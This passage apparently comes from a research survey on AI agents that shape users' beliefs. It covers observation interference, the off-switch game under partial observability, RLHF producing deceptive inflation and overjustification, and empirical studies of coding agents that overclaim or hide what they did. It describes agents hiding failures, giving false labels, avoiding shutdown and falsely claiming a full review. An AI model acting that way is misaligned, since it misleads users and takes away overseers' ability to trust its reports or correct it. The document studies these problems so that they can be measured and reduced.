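*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to an observer who sees only part of what happens. It adds an observation kernel for the observer and replaces the agent's type with a target variable, ψ = φ(s, a, s′), which can change at every step. The target can be the agent's goal, its next action or any hidden part of the state. The observer starts from a belief over states, predicts the agent's action with a Boltzmann policy, and corrects the prediction with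 each new observation.

The agent sees the full state and everything the observer sees, so it can calculate the observer's belief exactly. For a Bayesian observer, the true state and the observer's belief together are a sufficient statistic for the agent's decisions. But the expected reward is usually not linear in that belief, and the value of a plan can jump when the belief changes slightly. Lepers and colleagues therefore had to adapt a standard POMDP algorithm that relies on the value changing more smoothly with the belief.

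In the short conference version by Lepers and colleagues, one agent avoids a cell on its route because entering it would suggest the wrong goal. Another, whose observer receives noisy observations, takes a longer path where the observer can see it better.

The same planner can produce clear or misleading behaviour, depending on which observer beliefs it is rewarded for. The table shows this for a television that is not 8K, again with a starting belief of 0.3. The buyer assumes that the agent tells the truth about the resolution 80% of the time, says the opposite 10% of the time and says nothing the remaining 10%.

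| The agent says | Buyer's belief in 8K | Clarity: minus the distance from the truth | Obscurity: entropy of the belief, in bits | Sales: 1 if the buyer buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not 8K" | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.88 | 0 |
| "8K" | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.77 | 1 |

An agent with the clarity reward says "not 8K", one with the obscurity reward stays silent, and one with the sales reward says "8K". Miura and Zilberstein used the first two kinds of reward in their experiments. In 30 random mazes, they rewarded the agent more when the observer's belief was close to the truth, and in another 30 they rewarded it more when the observer was uncertain, using the same planning algorithm for both.

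In Miura and Zilberstein's model, the observer sees everything the agent does, yet finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete. They use tree search, with 10,000 simulated plans per step. Choosing the message and the action separately, instead of treating each pair as a single option, improved the results on some problems, most clearly one in which a robot sorts rubbish. When the robot drops a bottle in the wrong bin, an observer cannot tell whether the robot slipped or does not know where bottles go. The robot can say which bin it meant, for a small penalty.

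In these models, the observer never acts and does not suspect that the agent is choosing its behaviour to influence what they believe. A customer who realised that the agent was on commission would give "8K" much less weight than it has in the table. Miura and Zilberstein suggest modelling observers who reason more deeply, and leave tests with people to future work.

### When a helpful agent hides something

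An agent that shares the user's reward often has no reason to hide anything. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an agent tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics processors, on a machine that records no error messages by default. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without knowing the result, the user expects −0.5 from the experiment and should not run it. If the agent turns on error messages before installing, the user runs the experiment only when it will work, for an average of 0.5, so the best policy for both of them reveals errors.

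Emmons and colleagues ask whether this always holds. To define interference precisely, they compare signals with an ordering that goes back to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. A signal with distribution P̂(· | s) is at most as informative as one with distribution P(· | s) if there is a random procedure F such that, for every state s,

if X is drawn from P(· | s), then F(X) has the distribution P̂(· | s).

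The procedure must be the same in every state, because the person applying it does not know the state. For example, anyone with a phone app that is right 85% of the time can imitate one that is right 71% of the time by reversing a fifth of its readings at random. No one can get 85% accuracy from the 71% app's readings alone, so the 85% app is strictly more informative. Its owner can do at least as well in any decision, since they can imitate the owner of the 71% app.

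Some signals are not comparable in this way. Suppose one app recognises every 8K set but also reports "8K" for 30% of other sets, while a second app never reports "8K" wrongly but misses 30% of 8K sets. Neither app's readings can be turned into the other's, and which app is better depends on which mistake does more harm.

An action is observation-interfering if an otherwise equivalent action would give the user a strictly more informative signal, whatever the user does. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons an agent that shares the user's reward might choose such an action.

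### Hiding options to pass on information

Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those work with the user's other software. The user sees which versions are available, and the agent sees which are compatible. The agent cannot send a message, but it can remove any versions from the list. The user then installs a version from the list and receives a reward of 1 if it works.

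The agent's best policy is to remove every incompatible version. The user can then choose any version left on the list and be sure it will work. If only one of four available versions is compatible, a user with the full list has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. Removing a version is observation-interfering, since anyone could make the shorter list from the full one, but every optimal policy pair in this game requires it.

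This looks like a counterexample to the rule that information never has negative value. The rule holds for a single decision-maker because they can always ignore what they learn. With two players, an agent that always shows the full list loses its only way of telling the user which versions are compatible.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. If a user knows only that the agent has removed some versions, the shorter list is less informative than the full one. But if they know that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list. An agent interferes at the level of policies only if a different policy, with the same effects on the world, would be strictly more informative to a user who knows which policy the agent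 follows. By this definition, removing the incompatible versions is not interference.

They prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal policy pair without interference at this level. From the agent policies that belong to some optimal pair, they choose the one that leaves the user with the least expected uncertainty about the state. Suppose another policy with the same effects were strictly more informative. The user could convert its observations back into those from the first policy and act as before, so the second policy would also belong to an optimal pair. But it would leave the user less uncertain, which contradicts the choice of the first policy.

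The theorem does not guarantee honesty in the ordinary sense, because Blackwell's ordering does not depend on what words mean. An agent that calls every 8K set "not 8K" and every other set "8K" is as informative as one that uses the words correctly. A user who knows the labels are swapped can choose just as well as if they were correct, but a user who takes them literally buys only the wrong sets.

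The agent also doesn't need to shorten the list if it can tell the user which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the agent can send the user unlimited messages, some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions. The same is true if the agent has no private information. In both cases, the user can work out what the agent would have hidden and ignore it.

Emmons and colleagues do not think this resolves the question in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. For example, a customer who uses a shop's search filter to find an 8K television would usually rather see three suitable ones than all ten with a note about each.

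### Hiding facts to learn what the user prefers

An agent may also interfere because it needs information from the user. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers on a shared cluster. Each has either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are either AMD or Intel. The user has a weak preference between the two brands and a strong one between GPUs and CPUs, but the agent doesn't know either preference. It watches the user choose and later has to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine on the user's behalf.

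In Emmons and colleagues' version, the right brand is worth 1 now and the right kind of machine is worth 10 later. Suppose both computers on offer are CPU machines and all preferences are equally likely. A user who simply picks the better computer earns 1, but the choice reveals only their preferred brand. The agent then has to guess between GPU and CPU, which is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6.

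The agent can instead make one of the CPU machines look like a GPU machine. The user's choice then reveals which kind they prefer, and the agent earns the full 10 later. The user gets the right brand only half the time, so the total is 10.5.

A policy pair without interference can also reach 10.5 if the user agrees to pick the first computer when they prefer GPUs and the second when they prefer CPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because the user would have to ignore which computer they want now. In their terms, a user "acts naively" if the user takes the best immediate reward whenever their choice does not affect the state. In every optimal pair for this game, either the user does not act naively or the agent interferes, even at the level of whole policies.

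Letting the agent send messages does not help, because only the user has the missing information. If both sides can send unlimited messages, the user can state their preference and the agent no longer needs to interfere. Emmons and colleagues defend the example by pointing out that asking before every decision would be tiresome for the user. But an agent could ask once and remember the answer, which seems much better than showing a false label.

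### Hiding details from a user who makes mistakes

The third incentive can arise when neither side has private information. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The agent can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which setting is better. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4.

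A perfectly rational user would choose correctly with either document. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 makes more mistakes when the difference in value is small. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1. With the summary, they always see an expected difference of 4 and choose correctly 98% of the time. The average reward is

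½ × 7 × σ(7) + ½ × σ(1) ≈ 3.86 with the manual, and

4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.93 with the summary.

The benefit of hiding the values is less than 2%, and it depends on how error-prone the user is. At β = 0.5, the manual gives 3.71 and the summary 3.52, so hiding the values does harm. The summary becomes better at a β of about 0.8, but its advantage never exceeds about 0.09. So in this example, the more careless user should see the full manual. Such a user often chooses wrongly even with the summary, and knowing when the difference is 7 makes them more careful when it matters most.

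Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is some game in which the agent must interfere. This follows from the example because multiplying all the rewards by a number affects the user's choices in the same way as multiplying β by that number. More communication would not help here, since neither side has anything to tell the other.

The benefit in this example comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues give the intuition that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula does not account for length and would give the same result if both documents were one line long. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether people choose better with short summaries, and Emmons and colleagues say that the theory still needs tests with human subjects.

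### How much to hide

Hiding an option can convey information the agent has, but it also removes information the user could have used. Emmons and colleagues measure this trade-off in a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees the first quality of every product that the agent does not hide, and chooses among those products by the Boltzmann rule. The agent sees the second quality of some products and hides a fixed number of them. It does best by hiding the products with the lowest second quality, treating any second quality it cannot see as 0.5.

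The simulations ran 30,000 games for each setting. When the agent saw the second quality of two products and the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which in effect made the choice for the user. With a more rational user, hiding fewer products was better. When the agent had no private information, each extra hidden product lowered the reward.

The exact averages are easy to work out for two extreme users, one who chooses at random and one who always picks the product that looks best.

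| Products hidden | Random user, agent sees 2 | Best-looking product, agent sees 0 | Best-looking product, agent sees 2 | Best-looking product, agent sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

For a careful user and an agent that sees two products, hiding one raises the user's average by only 0.02. If the agent sees all five, hiding two or three raises it from 1.33 to 1.42. If the agent could tell the user the second quality of every product, the average would rise to 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little over half of that gain.

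The user in this game infers nothing from a product still being on the list. The agent also has to hide the same number of products every time, even when all of them are good. A more flexible agent or a more thoughtful user would do better, so these figures probably understate what hiding can achieve.

### Acting without asking

An agent that knows more than the user may do better by the user's own standards if it doesn't wait for permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. If the human knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always defer without loss. But if each side has private information, the best joint policy sometimes requires the agent to avoid being switched off, even though the human is rational and both have the same payoff. Giving the human more information,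 or the agent less, can make the agent defer less often. An agent that can report everything it has observed can always defer without loss, but adding a limited channel can reduce deference because it allows new joint plans in which the agent defers only selectively. More information or communication never lowers the best expected payoff, so a design that maximises payoff may leave the human with less control. The paper assumes a single decision and no payoff penalty for asking the human.

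### When the user or the agent is less than ideal

The results about optimal pairs assume that the agent and the user have fitted their policies to each other. The CUDA example depends little on this assumption, because a user who takes the shortened list at face value still chooses correctly, but it does require the agent to know what the user needs. Suppose a shopping agent hides every television that is not 8K from a customer who would be happy with any television. Under the price rule of Liang and colleagues, the customer loses part of a point if a hidden one was cheaper, and cannot tell this from the list alone.

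A shared reward matters more. Suppose the agent's reward is the customer's reward plus a commission of c for each sale, and the customer believes whatever the agent says. If a set is not 8K, a false claim earns the agent c − 1 and the truth earns 0. The agent therefore tells the truth when c is below 1. When c is above 1, it calls every set 8K, and the customer's average reward falls from 0.3 to −0.4. A small increase in the commission can therefore remove all the benefit of the agent's help.

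A smaller conflict is enough when the harm to the customer is smaller. If the agent hides a $1,000 set and the customer buys an equivalent one for $1,500, the customer loses a third of a point. The agent gains from hiding it if the extra commission on the more expensive set is worth more than a third of a point. The customer still gets an 8K television and may never find out about the cheaper one.

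The customer sees the same kind of shortened list whether the agent removed unsuitable sets or cheaper ones. If the customer expects half of the shortened lists to contain only 8K sets and half to contain none, buying from a shortened list is worth nothing on average. The benefit of hiding options therefore depends on how often agents share the customer's goals, and the theorems assume that they do.

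A developer who is unsure whether an agent shares the user's reward could forbid it from interfering. Emmons and colleagues' theorems suggest that this would do little harm when both sides can communicate easily and the user chooses well. Emmons and colleagues also suggest telling users when interference occurs and letting them override it. For example, a shop could show three televisions with a note that it has hidden seven others because they are not 8K, and a button to show them. Disclosure would not work for the false GPU label, because the label reveals the user's preference only if the user thinks it might be true.

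## Training an agent on the judgement of a user who sees only part of the state

Suppose a developer rewards a sales agent only for satisfying customers, and customers rate the conversation before their television arrives. They will give the same rating to a claim that the set is 8K whether or not it is true, so the agent can learn to call every television 8K even if nobody pays it a commission. Lang and colleagues study this problem for RLHF in general and prove which kinds of bad behaviour it can produce.

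### What the user compares

Standard RLHF assumes that a person comparing two trajectories saw both in full, but in Lang and colleagues' model only the agent sees the full state. A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of true states, and ω(τ) is the sequence of observations the user gets from it. Because the user is judging what has already happened, they need a belief about the whole trajectory. B(τ′ | ω) is the probability they give to trajectory τ′ after seeing ω.

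The user values what they saw by its expected return under this belief. If observations are deterministic, so that a given trajectory always looks the same, every trajectory has an observation return:

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | ω(τ)) × G(τ′),

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′. The user prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with the Boltzmann probability σ(β(G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂))).

B can be any probability distribution. A user could derive it from a prior over the policies the agent might follow, using Bayes' rule. The results don't depend on how the user arrives at B, but they assume it stays the same while training changes the agent.

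### The return that RLHF learns

The learning algorithm treats each recorded choice as a comparison of true returns. It looks for a return function Ĝ that satisfies

σ(β(Ĝ(τ₁) − Ĝ(τ₂))) = σ(β(G_obs(τ₁) − G_obs(τ₂)))

for every pair of trajectories. Since σ can be inverted, the two differences in return must be equal. Holding τ₂ fixed and varying τ₁ then shows that Ĝ is G_obs plus a constant.

The same argument shows that RLHF recovers the true return when the user sees everything. When the user sees only part of the state, collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because with unlimited data the algorithm learns exactly how good each trajectory looks to the user. Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs(π), the average observation return under policy π, instead of J(π), the average true return. DPO has the same problem, since it fits the same comparisons. *Modeling Human Beliefs about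 AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling the user's belief in reward learning, and also finds that RLHF without such a model infers the observation return.

### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang and colleagues measure how far the user's judgement of a trajectory is from the truth with two errors:

overestimation: E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

underestimation: E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

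At least one of these is always zero for a single trajectory, but a policy that produces many trajectories can have a positive average for both.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. It looks better partly because the user overestimates it more. Unlike some other measures of deception, this definition does not consider the agent's intent.

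A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J, meaning that the user understands its good work better but ends up worse off. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student instead spends the full hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but they never discuss the next steps.

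The paper's main theorem compares two policies, one that is best by the true measure J but not by J_obs, and one that is best by J_obs but not by J. If observations are deterministic, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

The proof starts from the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G for every trajectory. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives

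average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side rises. The left-hand side must rise too, so average overestimation rises, average underestimation falls, or both. The best-looking policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation if overestimation rises, because J_obs has also risen, and of overjustification if underestimation falls, because J has also fallen.

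The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It assumes that the best-looking policy is not the best one, and then limits how the two can differ. It doesn't show that RLHF always fails under partial observability, or how large the loss is when it does. In other examples, Lang and colleagues show that RLHF can select a suboptimal policy that is better than it looks, or an optimal policy that is worse than it looks.

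### A hidden installation failure

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent installs Nvidia's drivers for a reward of 1 and can then try to install CUDA. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The user sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally, so that the log shows any failure, or it can suppress error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further r.

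If the log ends after the drivers, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let p be the probability they give to a hidden failure. Stopping adds nothing, so the silence looks like −p(5 + r) to the user, while a visible failure looks like −5. Hiding therefore wins when

p < 5 ÷ (5 + r).

With r = 1, the agent hides failures unless the user is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. A stronger dislike of hiding therefore helps, but only if the user suspects that a failure may be hidden, so no penalty is large enough when p is zero.

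The table gives the total return of each policy with r = 1. In the first case, CUDA installs half the time and p is 0.5. In the second, it installs 10% of the time and p is 0.9.

| What the agent does | True return, first case | How it looks | True return, second case | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
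| Tries CUDA and hides any failure | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the policy that hides failures, which is deceptive inflation. The true loss is only half a point, but the user overestimates the agent's performance by 1.5 points.

In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious user would take the silence as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This behaviour, called overjustification, loses the agent 3.5 points.

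In the second case, the problem would remain even if the user trusted the agent more. If an agent tries to install CUDA and hides any failure, a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping, while a successful one appears in the log. Hiding failures therefore always looks better to the user than stopping, as long as success is possible. Trying to install CUDA is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. Below that level, stopping is the best policy, but RLHF can't find it whatever the user believes.

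Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training a reward model on the choices of a simulated user and computing the best policy for it. In this example, the agent switched from hiding failures to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. The test confirms the mathematics but provides no evidence about real users, because the simulated user followed the model's assumptions.

### Proof of work the user did not want

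In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. By default, the log shows only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in it. The agent can instead use a verbose setting that records everything, but the long log annoys the user, which reduces the value of a success by r.

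Here, the user must decide whether silence means that the agent installed NumPy or skipped it. Let q be the probability the user assigns to a silent success. If the installation works half the time and r = 1, then leaving out the value of Python, the policies compare as follows.

| What the agent does | True return | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | 2.5q − 0.5 |
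| Installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 5q |

RLHF selects verbose logging if q is below 0.3, and the agent gives up half a point of true return to prove that it did the work. If q is above 0.3, the agent doesn't try to install NumPy, because a trusting user gives it credit for the installation anyway.

Default logging is the best policy, but it always looks worse than skipping NumPy, because a silent success looks the same as no attempt and an attempt can also produce a visible error. A developer who responded to verbose logs by telling raters to be more trusting would therefore replace a loss of half a point with a loss of two points. Lang and colleagues' simulations mostly matched this threshold too, though in four settings the agent used verbose logging where the theory predicted it would skip NumPy.

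The incentives also apply to things outside the agent's control. In another example from the same paper, the agent starts in a good or bad situation by chance, and RLHF can teach it to hide a bad start, or to give up reward to show the user a good one.

### The television buyer's rating

Suppose the television buyer uses the trusting speaker model from earlier, in which the agent says "8K" about 95% of 8K sets and 5% of others. Hearing "8K" raises their belief that the set is 8K from 0.3 to 0.89, so they buy it and expect a reward of 0.78. If they hear "not 8K", they leave and get a reward of 0. The agent's reward is the value the buyer expects at the end of the conversation.

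| Average per visit | Agent reports the table | Agent always says "8K" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the buyer expects | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Reward the buyer gets | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 1.25 |
| Underestimation error | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Always saying "8K" is best for the agent and leaves the buyer 0.4 worse off on average. This is deceptive inflation rather than overjustification, because it doesn't change the underestimation error.

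The exact numbers in the speaker model matter less than its being fixed. The buyer can't distinguish a true claim of "8K" from a false one, so both have the same observation return whatever the buyer believes. The agent therefore does best by sending the higher-scoring message about every television, and no fixed belief can make the ratings favour an agent whose messages distinguish 8K sets from the others.

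If the buyer learns that the agent says "8K" about everything, they ignore the message and leave. They expect 0 and get 0, so their rating is accurate again.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the user is an ideal Bayesian who knows the agent's policy and how the world works, J_obs equals J for every policy. The user may misjudge individual trajectories, but these errors average to zero over the trajectories the policy produces. Such a user could rate the policy correctly without observing anything, by calculating its expected return. Training on these ratings would favour honesty, since an agent that reports the table would score 0.3 and one that always says "8K" would score 0.

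Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and the usual order of steps in RLHF makes them harder to meet. People rate an early version of the agent, and the reward model built from their ratings stays fixed while training changes the agent. The early agent may really have said "8K" about 95% of 8K sets and only 5% of others. The raters' trust would have been justified at the time, but the reward model would still reflect that trust after training had made the agent's claims less reliable.

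Collecting new ratings only partly solves this. Buyers who have caught on will leave after any claim of "8K", so the agent gains nothing from making the claim, even when it is true. Liang and colleagues, who propose collecting feedback in hindsight, criticise Lang and colleagues' model for stopping at the end of the interaction and leaving out the later harm of the deception to the user.

### How much depends on the assumptions

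Real people aren't Boltzmann-rational, but Lang and colleagues show that a different way of choosing would not always help. In a television version of their example, a customer sees only whether a sealed box arrives. The agent can order an 8K set, which arrives 95% of the time, order a 4K set, which always arrives, or order nothing. The 8K order is best for this customer. RLHF trains the agent to order the 4K set if the customer's choices favour a box, because that box is certain to arrive, and to order nothing if they favour no box. No rule for choosing between "box" and "no box" can make RLHF favour the 8K order, because the customer's choices contain no information about what is inside.

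The assumption of deterministic observations matters more. If a trajectory can look different on different occasions, the recorded choice frequency is an average over those appearances, and the algorithm applies the inverse of σ to that average. Suppose one trajectory looks worth 0 half the time and 4 the other half, while another always looks worth 0. The average difference in observation return is 2. But with β = 1, the user prefers the first trajectory 74% of the time, so the algorithm infers a difference of only about 1.05.

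RLHF therefore no longer learns the observation return exactly. The proof still shows that any policy that looks better on average but is worse must have at least one of the two failures. However, the theorem no longer guarantees that RLHF will select the best-looking policy. Practical training also lacks this guarantee, since it uses limited data and usually penalises the agent for moving too far from its starting point.

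The user in the model also doesn't remember earlier comparisons. A real rater who discovers a hidden failure will probably become more suspicious, which could raise p above the 83% needed to stop the hiding. But the same suspicion makes an agent attempt installations that are likely to fail, so whether memory helps depends on the task.

Finally, observations in the model depend on the state and not directly on the agent's actions. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that tell users the results of the agent's own actions, such as one that manages someone's money and falsely reports gains. A modeller can still represent such reports by making the agent's last message part of the state, as the television example requires. The user's belief then depends on how they interpret the message, and therefore on their speaker model.

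Lang and colleagues also concede that nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex environment. The proof needs only the overall value that the user gives to what they saw, so a rough impression would be enough. A developer who wanted to correct for the user's belief would have a bigger problem, because the developer would have to know what that belief is.

### Evidence from human raters

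In the best-known experiment with human raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the output was correct. The evaluators were limited by time rather than by access to the facts. They could consult the passage or run the program, but had only three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

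RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues also looked at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the programming problems, evaluators accepted 30% of the wrong outputs before RLHF and 48% after. On the question-answering problems, the figure rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

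The trained programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though they were wrong. The reward in this task was 1 if a program passed the two simplest available tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. In the theory's terms, the reward came from a narrow set of observations, and training produced programs that looked good under similar observations.

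Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. In the question-answering task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples didn't contain enough information to find the right answer. The agent therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive. This is almost the reverse of Lang and colleagues' model, because here the agent lacked information.

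Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the question-answering task with a general reward model. With a newer base model and the bugs fixed, RLHF appeared to improve correctness greatly, and they found no evidence that it taught the model to mislead. They did not rerun the programming experiment, and they say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. So the incentive remains plausible, but the question-answering results are now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

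### Evidence from agents' reports of their own work

Today's coding agents are closer to Lang and colleagues' model because they may read hundreds of files and run many commands before the user sees a short final report. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that checking all this takes more work as tasks get more complex, so evaluators have to rely on partial evidence.

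In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reports are accurate. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for every model to read in full, and the prompt asked the agent to say what its review had covered. The researchers then compared the report with a record of what the agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

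The table shows the results for one model from each developer, as percentages of all runs.

| Model | Read from every file | Missed files and said so | Missed files and did not say so | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
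| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

Agents missed at least one file in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those the report was misleading because it either falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the missed files. Gemini's figures come from 40 runs instead of 100 because it refused three of the tasks. A language model sorted the reports into these categories, but the record of which files the agent had read came directly from its tool calls.

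Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file, so a user who relied on such a report would overestimate the quality of the review as well as its coverage.

Reports from ordinary use show similar problems. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Smyth and colleagues, because the tasks were more varied than file reviews and one wrong detail in a long report was enough to count.

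Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the user's request was unfinished. A rater who saw only the passing tests and the report would probably have given full credit.

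*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied failures that users reported, and 679 of the reports (10.3%) described an agent that misrepresented what it had done. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages (median three) to deal with a challenged claim. These cases leave out false claims that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to earn a good rating.

Developers have acknowledged the problem too. Lang and colleagues cite the system card for OpenAI's o1, an older model, as evidence that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims. According to one of those cards, Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents working under it) without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the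 misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

All this evidence concerns inflated reports. The counts would not include an agent that ran needless tests to impress the user, so they are of little use for estimating how common overjustification is.

They also don't show that training on users' judgements caused the false reports, because Smyth and colleagues did not compare the finished models they tested with versions from before RLHF. An agent could also report falsely because it lost track of which files it had read, or because it copied the confident style of reports in its training data. Yang and colleagues cite more direct evidence about training. While learning to predict the output of software tools, a model called Qwen-AgentWorld began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an automated judge without making the predictions more accurate. But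 judges aren't always so easy to influence. In another test that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

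## Correcting for what the user could not see

A developer who knows that users will overrate work they cannot see can infer what a user believed when giving a rating and interpret the rating accordingly. Alternatively, the developer can wait to collect the rating until the user knows how things turned out.

### Interpreting a rating through the user's belief

Lang and colleagues propose treating a rating as a judgement of what the user thought the agent did, whereas ordinary RLHF treats it as a judgement of what the agent actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a follow-up by Lang and Forré, gives the example of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that these evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval is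 evidence that they like grasping, and training can then reward real grasps.

This requires only a small change to the algorithm. As before, the reward model gives each state a reward and adds these up into a return Ĝ for each trajectory. Ordinary RLHF predicts the user's choice from the difference between two values of Ĝ. The corrected version first averages Ĝ over what the user believed after seeing each observation sequence, so it predicts that the user prefers ω₁ to ω₂ with probability

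σ(β(Σ B(τ | ω₁) Ĝ(τ) − Σ B(τ | ω₂) Ĝ(τ))).

Training then adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the recorded choices. The developer has to supply the user's belief, B, and the inverse temperature, β.

### What the choices leave open

Even with the correct B and unlimited data, the choices may not determine the true return. Suppose an agent decides whether to order a television for a customer. The customer sees that the agent has ordered a set, but not its resolution, and knows only that 30% of sets are 8K. Ordering an 8K set and ordering any other set are then trajectories that look the same to the customer.

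Let x be the return from an 8K order and y the return from any other. The true values are x = 1 and y = −1, so every order looks worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to the customer, while not ordering is worth 0. The developer learns only that 0.3x + 0.7y = −0.4. The true values fit this equation, but so do x = −2.5 and y = 0.5, which describe a customer who dislikes 8K.

An agent trained on the wrong pair would order only the sets that are not 8K, and the customer would average −0.7. Ordinary RLHF would have done less harm, because it would have learned that every order is worth −0.4 and trained the agent to order nothing, for an average of 0. Lang and colleagues also report an example in which a return that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

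Their Theorem 5.2 describes exactly what remains unknown. A return function Ĝ fits all the choices if and only if

Ĝ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ. They call the intersection of these two spaces the ambiguity.

The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the user's belief, whatever the user has seen. In the example, these changes add 7k to the return of an 8K order and subtract 3k from the return of any other order, since 0.3 × 7k equals 0.7 × 3k. The wrong pair above has k = −0.5, and we cannot infer k from anything this customer chooses.

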